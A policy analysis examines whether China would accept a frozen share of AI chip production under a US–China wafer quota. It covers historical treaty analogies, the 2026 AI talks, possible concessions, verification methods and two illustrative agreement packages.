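*AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from the American think tank R Street, uses the episode to warn against formal limits on AI. It argues that the remaining signatories had spent years planning around restrictions that Japan no longer recognised. That is partly true, but Japan could not lawfully exceed the limits until 1937, so the others had two years' warning. The United States had also chosen to build fewer ships than the treaty allowed.

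R Street's other objection is that AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage", because parameter counts don't reliably measure a model's capability. This is a good argument against a treaty on what models can do, but a weaker one against a wafer quota, because inspectors can count wafers in a small number of large factories. However, wafers are less comparable between countries than tonnage was. A ton of Japanese battleship was worth about as much as a ton of American battleship, while a Huawei wafer provides about a ninth of the computing power of an Nvidia wafer.

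Japan's share was also much larger than China's would be. Japan had three tons of ships for every five American tons, while Huawei makes about one unit of computing power for every 26 that Nvidia makes. Geography compensated Japan for its smaller fleet, which could still dominate nearby waters. Chips give no such local advantage, because a data centre in Tennessee can support operations in the Taiwan Strait.

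China would probably resent a written agreement that gave it a permanently smaller quota, and domestic critics could easily attack it, as they did the naval ratio in Japan. China attended the Washington conference, which set that ratio, as a weak country whose territory the great powers were discussing, and Chinese schools teach the "unequal treaties" of the nineteenth century as a national humiliation.

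### Beijing's position on AI limits

Chinese policy documents on AI emphasise access and equal rights. The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 states that all countries, whatever their size or strength, have an equal right to develop and use AI. It opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, which in practice means American export controls.

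Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. The plan supports safety testing and risk management. It also calls for building data centres and computing infrastructure faster and for helping developing countries obtain them. A worldwide cap on AI chips would conflict with the plan's aim of more computing power for more countries, although the plan does not rule out a production limit.

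*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a government white paper of November 2025, states that the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals should make deep cuts first and that export controls should not obstruct the peaceful use of technology. On military AI, it calls for human control and for countries not to seek absolute military advantage. The white paper does not apply the principle on nuclear cuts to chips. If Beijing did, the United States would have to reduce its chip output before China accepted a limit.

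No Chinese official is known to have discussed a ceiling on chip production. However, in a joint statement in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and foreign researchers, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan, recommended that governments require registration of training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability. Such a rule would apply equally to Chinese and American companies and would not limit how many chips either country could make.

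Chinese officials also continue to describe technology restrictions as illegitimate. At a press conference on 12 November 2026, a BBC journalist asked how Beijing would respond if a spying scandal at Nvidia led to tighter export controls. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied that Washington should stop using invented spy stories as a pretext (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 12, 2026*, 2026). Mao said relations should rest on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Of these, reciprocity would be the hardest to reconcile with a frozen share.

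### The AI talks of 2026

The first official US–China dialogue on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024 and achieved little. The United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent diplomats who wanted to discuss export controls (Singer, 2026, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*). That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

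Trump and Xi revived the dialogue at their summit in Beijing in May 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would work on best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the two governments had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026).

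Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September to discuss trade and AI. The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) reports that Bessent called the talks successful. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the AI part as the first dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Export controls and rare earths are natural subjects for trade negotiators, so discussing AI under this mechanism makes it easier for Beijing to link AI safety to chip access.

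During Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI-related incidents and to hold another round of their AI dialogue in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The summit made no major breakthrough, but analysts quoted in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) considered such working-level steps important.

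By 17 November the next round had not taken place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had announced who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Neither government is known to have since published an outcome from the November round.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington had announced tighter limits on China's access to AI chips. They left the dispute over chips and export controls unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the value of "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said he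 would not allow strong regulation to suppress superintelligence. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call to keep the technology under human control. For now, neither government looks ready to negotiate a production cap.

### How Beijing would probably respond to a frozen share

The table compares the gap in each case where one country was clearly behind. The shares are of the combined total for that country and the United States.

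| Subject | Country behind | Its share | Limit requested | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads, 2025 | China | 14% | None specified | Refuses to negotiate |
| Weapons plutonium | China | 7% | No new production | No declaration |
| Nuclear tests to 1996 | China | 4% | None for anyone | Signed |
| Capital ships, 1922 | Japan | 38% | 5:3 ratio | Signed, gave notice in 1934 |
| AI computing power, 2026 | China | 4% | Frozen share | Not yet asked |

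China is more willing to sign a treaty that states the same rule for everyone, and the size of the gap does not predict its response. It accepted the test ban when its share was 4% but refuses to negotiate over warheads when its share is 14%. A wafer quota that froze shares would instead give China a smaller number in the text itself.

By September 1996 China had completed the nuclear tests it most wanted, so it gave up relatively little by stopping. But its most valuable expansion in chips is still to come, especially in memory. That suggests Beijing would resist a long freeze more strongly than it resisted the test ban.

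McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China under Biden, expects Beijing to treat any limit on its AI capabilities as arms control and to refuse it. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he writes that Chinese military strategists see arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages. Some of them believe that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. McGuire doubts China would keep to an agreement while it thinks it can catch up.

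His remedy is to tighten export controls until the gap is so wide that Beijing wants limits on the United States. The nuclear record counts against this, because decades of American superiority have not brought China into talks on reductions. The naval treaty supports him better, because Japan accepted a smaller share when facing a richer rival that was building quickly.

The difference may be how much each country stood to lose by waiting. The American nuclear stockpile has not grown in recent years, so China has lost little by refusing to negotiate and has improved its position by building. Japan in 1921 expected to fall further behind each year. China's position in chips until about 2028 looks more like Japan's, so its refusal to negotiate over nuclear weapons is a less reliable guide to how it would respond to a wafer quota. Tighter export controls would increase the pressure on China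 to negotiate, but they would also strengthen its complaint that its baseline was unfair.

More hopeful analysts expect progress on a different kind of agreement. Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that China has begun to invest more in AI safety and that the Shanghai AI Lab now tests models for extreme risks. He wants the two governments to compare testing methods but rejects any exchange of "chips for safety". MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, recommend that each side share its practices without making them conditional on the other's. They would keep export controls out of the talks and would not aim for a binding treaty.

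A wafer quota would need a binding exchange of limits, which all of these authors want to avoid or at least postpone. Negotiators also could not easily keep export controls out of the exchange, since those controls largely determine China's baseline. The dialogue could still help by building contacts and a working incident channel. But even if it succeeded on the terms that Singer or MacCarthy and Schonander propose, it would not bring the two governments much closer to agreeing on production shares.

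If the United States proposed an indefinite freeze at China's 2026 share of computing power, China would very probably refuse. It would be more likely to accept a freeze with a fixed end date, particularly if it expected to fall further behind without one. The textile agreement shows that China can accept a special numerical limit if the limit rises over time and expires, and if the alternative is worse. The naval treaty suggests that even a government with good reasons to sign may not be able to hold off domestic opposition to a smaller share for long.

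## Terms that could bring Beijing in

Other countries could offer Beijing concessions in return for accepting a smaller quota than it wants. These differ in how much they would help China and in how easily the other countries could withdraw them if China cheated or left the agreement.

| Concession | What China gains | Cost to the others | How easily they can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign HBM | Processors from dies SMIC can already make | Memory that Nvidia might have used | Easily, if deliveries are small and frequent |
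| New equipment | More production lines | Chinese capacity that outlasts the treaty | Hardly at all |
| Servicing | Existing lines keep running | Little | Fairly easily, but the effect is slow |
| Finished chips | Computing power without domestic wafers | A smaller American lead | Not after delivery |
| Remote computing | Use of foreign chips | Little, with supervision | Almost at once |
| Cuts by leading producers | A larger share | Very large | With difficulty, if they close lines |
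| Equal vote | A veto over changes | Slower decisions | Only with China's consent |
| Fixed review date | A chance to renegotiate | Less certainty | Not before the date |

### Foreign memory

In the 2025 trade talks, Beijing asked for looser controls on HBM and, according to Patel and colleagues, on the equipment for making it, but not on lithography machines. SMIC could use more HBM to turn its surplus dies into finished processors, while another lithography machine would only add to the surplus.

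The amount of foreign HBM needed is modest. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei might make 0.35 million H100-equivalents in 2027, compared with 0.88 million in 2026. To fill the gap with Ascend 910Cs, it would need to make about 670,000 more of them, which would take 5.4 million stacks of HBM at eight per processor. Samsung shipped more than that to China in the month before the US controls took effect. If Huawei also made as many chips with slower memory as it planned for 2026, 1.6 million stacks of HBM would be enough.

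How much the other producers would lose from HBM sales to China depends on whether the quota limits Nvidia. Without a quota, every stack sold to China is one that Nvidia or another foreign customer could have used. If a quota stopped Nvidia's output from growing, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would have spare HBM capacity and would probably press their governments to allow the sales.

Washington could stop deliveries at any time, but it could not recover memory already in China. Quarterly deliveries of 1.3 million stacks would limit that risk. If China left the agreement just after a delivery, it would have enough extra memory for about 170,000 processors, or 130,000 H100-equivalents. Beijing would dislike quarterly deliveries because Washington could interrupt them every three months. A reserve stored in China under inspectors' seals would give Beijing some protection, although nothing would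 physically prevent China from breaking the seals.

### Equipment and servicing

New equipment would be worth more to China in the long run, but it is also the riskiest concession for everyone else. A machine installed at SMIC or CXMT would keep working for years even if China left the agreement. HBM equipment is especially sensitive because it would permanently ease China's tightest limit. Patel and colleagues argue that well-designed sanctions could greatly slow CXMT's conversion of ordinary memory lines to HBM. Washington should therefore find it much easier to allow sales of HBM than sales of the equipment to make it.

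Equipment licences can at least be limited in scope. SK Hynix's American subsidiary Solidigm wants to install US-made flash memory equipment at its plant in Dalian, and SK Hynix has made approval a condition for funding its planned American factory, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *World’s most valuable memory chip maker to US* (2026), which cites Reuters. This is a much easier case than SMIC because the plant has a foreign owner and flash memory is used for storage and cannot replace HBM. But it shows that companies already bargain over equipment for a particular plant.

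Congress may leave little room for such bargains. The Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Senate bills would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers. Other proposals would let Congress review licences for advanced AI chips.

Servicing is a safer offer. Promising that ASML would keep up regular maintenance on every declared machine would protect China's existing output without adding to it. If China left the agreement, the visits and spare parts would stop and production would decline gradually, though perhaps less than Washington hoped, since Chinese fabs have learned to upgrade older scanners themselves. The promise would also encourage honest declarations, because ASML would not service an undeclared machine.

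### Finished chips in place of domestic output

Washington might prefer to offer Nvidia processors in exchange for lower Chinese production. Beijing's handling of the H20 and H200 suggests it would accept only a limited number on those terms.

The H20 was a weaker processor that Nvidia designed to meet US export rules. Washington banned it in 2025 and then agreed to license it, but Chinese officials pressed large technology companies not to buy it. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Beijing would change course as soon as Huawei ran out of HBM. They also considered whether Beijing was holding out for a better chip.

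In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of a better chip, the H200. It has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than the Ascend 910C, according to *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026). By April 2026 Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million. Washington approved sales to ten of those companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but in July US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

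Beijing was now the main obstacle. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), The Information reported in July that Chinese officials might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total. Companies could train models on them but were to prefer Chinese processors for running the models. In August ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Washington had licensed up to 100,000 for each company, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

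By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so these chips had roughly two-thirds of the computing power Huawei produces in a year. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them in the previous quarter.

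Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's H200 chips. By the end of October, a server with eight of them cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times its price a year earlier. Beijing therefore accepted a shortage of computing power to protect demand for domestic processors. It would probably take some Nvidia chips for training to add to its own production, but accepting them as a replacement for SMIC's output would reverse the policy it has followed all year.

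Finished chips are also hard for Washington to take back, whereas the operator of a remote computing service can end access and keep the hardware. Patel and colleagues add that inspecting processors is much easier in Malaysia than in China. But Beijing does not let companies send large volumes of data abroad, so remote computing suits training models better than serving Chinese users.

The American rule of November 2026 has made this offer more valuable, because it restricts access that an agreement could restore, but less credible, because it shows how quickly Washington can withdraw that access. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused Washington of stretching the definition of national security, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Beijing evidently values the access but would be unlikely to close a production line in return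 for a service that another rule could end.

### Whether domestic substitution is irreversible

Chinese state media present the move to domestic chips as something no concession could change. In November Ma cited industry observers who called the trend "irreversible" and pointed to SMIC's sales and Chinese-made lithography equipment as evidence. One equipment manufacturer said its machines had processed more than 10 million wafers and worked more than 92% of the time.

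The lithography example does not show that China can replace the ASML machines on SMIC's 7 nm-class lines, because the machine on display was a dry scanner, not an immersion scanner. The sales figures are better evidence of demand, but they come from a period when companies had few alternatives.

Chinese companies would also buy many more foreign processors if they could. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered over 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 cards, according to Reuters reporting cited by AsiaOne. Chinese chips are replacing foreign ones at the present speed partly because of import restrictions, which Beijing could lift within days.

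China's goal of self-sufficiency in chips looks much firmer. Patel and colleagues point out that China began pursuing it before the export controls, and the 600,000 processors in Hong Kong show how much Beijing will give up for it. Negotiators should therefore assume that no offer would persuade China to stop developing its own fabs. Beijing could still accept a few years' limit on how many AI wafers those fabs process, particularly if the fabs could keep improving.

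### Selling chips by total computing power

Phillips-Robins and Tan propose that Washington let American companies sell chips to China that are no better than the best ones China makes in commercial volumes, as long as the United States keeps perhaps eight or nine times as much total computing power as China. In April, they estimated that the United States had 9 to 12 times as much. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants to stop sales whenever the ratio falls below 10 to 1.

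The number of chips this would allow depends heavily on how much computing power China already has. Suppose the United States has 30 million H100-equivalents:

| Actual ratio | China's present stock | Sales allowed at 8 to 1 | Sales allowed at 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 1 | 2.5 million | 1.25 million | 0.5 million |
| 9 to 1 | 3.3 million | 0.4 million | None |
| 7 to 1 | 4.3 million | None | None |

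Epoch AI's estimates of each country's share imply a ratio of about 7 to 1, so even the more generous rule might allow nothing. Phillips-Robins and Tan acknowledge that China's stock is hard to estimate. They criticise Moolenaar's idea of a single yearly figure from the intelligence agencies, because one error would affect a whole year of orders. They suggest choosing a cautious ratio if underestimating China is the greater danger.

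The plan would fit a wafer quota in one respect. If a memory shortage kept China's production below its quota, imports could make up the difference without changing the balance between the two countries. Declarations would also reduce guesswork, and China could earn more imports by proving that its stock was smaller than Washington feared.

Beijing would have two serious objections. Once China reached the maximum, every processor Huawei made would reduce permitted imports by the same amount, so expanding domestic production would not increase China's total. The quality limit would also leave Nvidia selling chips that compete directly with Huawei's. The H200 would fail the quality test because it outperforms the 910C, but that is why Beijing has admitted any H200s.

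### Deeper cuts, an equal vote and a review date

Beijing could ask the largest producers to cut first, as it does in nuclear disarmament. For chips, this would take a large cut to improve China's position slightly. If Nvidia cut its output by 10% from the 2026 level, it would give up 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what Huawei makes, but Huawei's share of the two companies' output would rise only from 3.7% to 4.1%. Raising Huawei's limit by 0.1 million H100-equivalents would increase its share by the same amount.

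Washington would give up less by starting the limits on the leading producers a year earlier than by accepting a permanent cut. If Nvidia's limit began in 2027 and China's in 2028, Huawei would gain little output in 2027 because it would probably lack the memory to exceed a freeze. But SMIC could use the year to stockpile dies, so inspectors would have to count them from the start.

Giving Beijing an equal vote on a body like the Executive Council proposed by Scher and colleagues would partly make up for the agreement's unequal production figures without changing any wafer quota. It would also give China a veto over new restrictions. But China could then block an investigation of itself, which is a danger for Washington. A sensible rule would require both governments to agree to any quota change but let either one order an inspection.

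China would also want assurances about new members, because the draft lets the council add other countries. If South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands joined and the council moved to majority voting, American allies could outvote China. Taiwan is a harder case because the agreement could not work without TSMC's factories, but Beijing would not accept Taiwan as a sovereign member.

A fixed date resembles the bargains the two governments already make, in which each side suspends a measure for a limited time and can bring it back. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to Ng. In November Beijing extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, which the chip industry uses. It kept the option of retaliating while it waited to see how Washington would enforce the new chip rules, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation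 after Nvidia saga* (2026).

The best review date for China is probably late 2028. Ma reports that, according to SMIC's Zhao Haijun, the prevailing industry view was that a severe shortage of chip capacity would last until the middle or second half of that year. Zhao expected supply and demand for AI memory to be roughly balanced afterwards. At an earlier review, China would still be short of memory and bargaining from weakness. If the review came much later, China might by then have spent years unable to use memory that its own factories were producing.

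### What a declaration would expose

In exchange for an agreement, China would also have to disclose information about its chip industry. To set a credible baseline, inspectors would need the location and real owner of each factory, a list of its machines, and records of the wafers it has processed and the dies that worked. They would also need to know how many unused dies and memory stacks are in storage.

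Much of this information could lead to new sanctions. A list of factories would show which plants work for Huawei, and serial numbers would show which company originally bought a machine that SMIC now uses. Yield records could be even more useful to Washington. If they showed that most defects came from one step, the US government would know which machine or chemical to restrict next.

One case suggests that exposure can close a supply route quickly. Patel and colleagues say they identified suppliers sending HBM to China attached to non-functional chips, first privately in January 2025 and then in public. They believe this stopped the trade, because the suppliers' revenue returned to normal. They also want controls to cover the packaging companies that work with CXMT. A declaration naming these companies would give American officials a list of companies to target.

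The United States and its partners would face similar risks. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information, and TSMC's yield data would be extremely valuable to SMIC, so neither country's engineers should inspect the other's fabs alone. Inspectors from countries without an advanced chip industry would be safer, although they would need a lot of training.

### How inspectors could check it

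According to Koopmanschap and Barten, most existing capacity would enter an agreement through declarations, and inspectors and intelligence agencies would then look for anything undeclared. They designed this sequence for chips and data centres. Applying it to fabs extends their idea, but a factory is harder to move or hide than a crate of processors.

Inspectors could begin by comparing the declared machines with manufacturers' delivery records. They could then compare each fab's declared wafers with the use of its lithography machines. If SMIC declared 20,600 advanced wafers a month, and each needed 60 passes on an immersion scanner, the machines should record about 1.24 million passes a month. If their logs showed 2.1 million, SMIC would have to explain the other 864,000, which would be enough for another 14,400 wafers. A denser process that needs more passes per wafer could be an honest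 explanation, so inspectors would also need to know which process each line was running.

Tracking finished chips would let inspectors check SMIC's declared yields. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that follows each new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a monitored facility. At a 38% yield, 10,000 wafers of Ascend 950 dies should produce about 270,000 processors. If 350,000 appeared, either the yield was close to 49% or SMIC had processed nearly 3,000 undeclared wafers. Stored dies from earlier production would complicate the calculation unless inspectors had counted them at the start.

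Tracking has to start early because tracing chips afterwards is unreliable. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide to particular companies, and could trace another 1.12 million to China but not to a particular company.

Interviews and protection for whistleblowers could reveal what the records omit. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider these methods effective for verifying many kinds of claims, including those about chip production. They also argue that physical access can often replace verification technology that does not exist yet. In China, however, employees would take a serious risk by talking to foreign inspectors, so verification would probably have to rely more on machine logs and chip counts.

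The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that inspections can be intrusive and still protect some secrets. Members must declare their weapons and production plants within 30 days of joining. During surprise inspections, a factory may cover sensitive equipment or restrict access, provided it tries to satisfy the inspectors in another way. China joined in 1997 and declared a weapons programme that it said it had ended. But the convention required every member to give up chemical weapons, whereas a declared chip factory would still be competing with foreign ones.

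### Immunity and staged disclosure

The other governments could promise not to use a declaration as grounds for sanctions or prosecutions over past purchases. No known published proposal for a wafer quota includes such immunity, so the terms given here are inferred from the problem it is meant to address.

Immunity would have to protect the foreign sellers as well as SMIC and Huawei. Otherwise, declaring the machines would expose Beijing's suppliers to American prosecution, which could make other suppliers wary. Immunity should cover only declared machines bought before a date that has already passed, so that nobody could rush to buy restricted machines before the deadline.

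Inspectors could count the machines without knowing who sold them. An agreement could let China omit the sellers' names, but this would offer limited secrecy because manufacturers can trace serial numbers to the first buyer. The protection would therefore depend mainly on what governments promised to do with the information.

Washington may find that promise hard to keep. A president can tell the Commerce Department not to blacklist a declared fab, but Congress can later pass a law requiring the department to blacklist it. In November, House Speaker Mike Johnson said agreement was growing in Congress on limiting chip exports to China, Ma reports. Immunity approved by Congress would be more durable than a presidential assurance but much harder to obtain. Japan and the Netherlands would need to make matching promises under their own laws.

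Disclosing in stages would limit how much China revealed before it received anything in return. At the start, China could give totals for its advanced factories, scanners and stored dies, and an encrypted list of the details. A digital fingerprint of the list would show whether it was later changed. China would then open a few sites when the first memory chips arrived, and provide yield records before its quota could grow.

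China could exploit this approach by moving equipment between stages. The encrypted list would make that easier to detect, but it could not reveal a factory that China had left off at the start. Washington would also have to deliver some memory before it had complete information. It could keep the deliveries small to limit any loss, and stop them if the list proved false.

### How secrecy could cost China output

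If quotas were based on declared capacity, China would lose production rights by hiding factories. Suppose SMIC's advanced lines could process 35,000 wafers a month and undeclared Huawei-linked plants another 20,000. Declaring those plants would raise China's capacity baseline from 420,000 to 660,000 wafers a year. The difference of 240,000 is more than twice what Huawei is estimated to use for AI processors in 2026.

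The hidden plants could still supply chips secretly, or serve as a reserve in case the agreement collapsed. But every AI chip they made would have to avoid the tracking system at the packaging plant and the data centre. If inspectors found one of these fabs, China could lose both its output and any immunity for its equipment.

Secrecy could hurt China even if nobody found an undeclared factory, because American negotiators who suspected that some existed would ask for a lower quota to allow for them. If they assumed that such factories made 4,000 AI wafers a month and subtracted these from Huawei's roughly 8,000, Huawei would lose about half its quota, even if the suspected factories were making nothing.

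This argument is much weaker if the baseline counts only past AI wafers. A new plant with no output would add nothing to the baseline, and declaring it would only reveal its location to Washington. Negotiators could fix that by giving each declared plant a small initial allowance, although China might then declare many buildings that had never been ready to make chips. Requiring each plant to have a working production line would prevent most of that.

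### A sample package near present output

The two packages below are illustrations, and neither government has proposed them. As in the earlier comparisons, Huawei stands for China and Nvidia for the other producers. Both packages start in January 2027 to match the available forecasts, although no treaty could be ready by then.

| Term | Near present output | With growth room |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Two years | Four years |
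| Huawei's yearly limit | 93,000 wafers and 0.88 million H100-equivalents | From 112,000 wafers and 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2027 to 193,000 and 5 million in 2030 |
| Nvidia's yearly limit | 260,000 wafers and 23 million H100-equivalents | The same |
| Foreign HBM for China | Up to 5.4 million stacks in 2027 | About 7 million stacks in 2027 and 3 million in 2028 |
| Equipment | Servicing for declared machines | Servicing, plus replacement of worn-out machines |
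| Capacity | No limit on construction | Separate limits on advanced logic and HBM lines |
| Disclosure | Sites, machines and stocks in stages | The same, with yield records before the first increase |
| Past purchases | Immunity for declared machines | The same |
| Decisions | Equal votes; either side can order an inspection | The same |
| End | Expires unless both sides extend it | Review in 2029; expires after 2030 unless both sides extend it |

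The memory makes the two-year package attractive to Beijing. Huawei could produce 1.76 million H100-equivalents over the two years, compared with 1.35 million without an agreement if it had only Chinese HBM. Its yearly share would stay at 3.7% instead of falling to about 1% in 2028. If Huawei would also make 750,000 processors a year with slower memory without an agreement, its total would be 2.1 million, about 0.3 million more than under the package.

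Beijing would still have to accept a written limit far below its rival's and reveal factories it has kept quiet about. The equal vote and the expiry date would make the lower limit easier to defend. Its willingness to reveal the factories would depend on whether Chinese officials believed the promise of immunity. They would probably insist that the first memory chips arrive on the same day as the first declaration.

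The bargain looks poor for Washington if the only aim is to restrain China. Nvidia would produce about 100 million fewer H100-equivalents over two years, while Huawei's limit would hardly reduce what it could make with Chinese HBM. The bargain makes sense only if the United States also wants to slow its own AI companies and fears that China would catch up while they slowed down. In that case, a few million memory stacks and a guarantee of servicing would be a small concession.

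American negotiators would probably try to offer remote computing instead of memory. Access to about 0.5 million H100-equivalents in supervised data centres abroad would give China as much computing power in 2027 as the memory would, and Washington could withdraw it faster. Beijing would probably reply that rented processors would leave SMIC's dies unused. Both governments might accept an offer that combined some memory with some rented computing.

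### A sample package with growth room

The four-year package lets Huawei's wafer supply grow by 20% a year. If the computing power from each SMIC wafer stayed flat until 2030, when the company's next process, N+4, raised it by a fifth, Huawei would make about 2.2 million H100-equivalents that year. Better yields and designs could raise that to as much as the limit of 5 million. Across that range, Huawei's share of the two companies' output would be between 9% and 18%.

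Beijing would compare the package with what Huawei could make without an agreement, which is very uncertain. In the optimistic forecast for Chinese memory, Huawei makes about 20 million H100-equivalents between 2027 and 2030. The package would allow it between 6 and 11 million. If Chinese memory makers fell well short of that forecast and Huawei could make only 5 million in 2030, the package might not reduce its output that year.

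China's relative position looks better. Under the same optimistic forecast, Huawei's share in 2030 would be 9% to 18% with the package, compared with 3% to 15% without an agreement, depending on how fast Nvidia grew. Beijing could reasonably accept if it cared mainly about its gap with the United States, but probably would not if it wanted as many chips as possible for its own economy.

Each yearly increase in the quota would depend on inspectors certifying the previous year's output. Beijing would worry that Washington could block the increases with endless complaints, and Beijing's equal vote would not help if a deadlock left the quota unchanged. Each increase could instead take effect after six months unless inspectors had identified a specific violation.

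Washington would take the larger risk. Under the quota, Nvidia would make more than 250 million fewer H100-equivalents over the four years, even if its unrestricted output stopped growing in 2028. Huawei's yearly output could meanwhile rise almost sixfold from its 2026 level. If China then left the agreement, the separate capacity limits would reduce the danger but not remove it.

The United States could ask for a 2030 ceiling of 3 million H100-equivalents instead of 5 million, which would hold Huawei's share below 12%. China would then lose most of the benefit of improving its yields and designs, and would have less reason to give up its own path to 2030.
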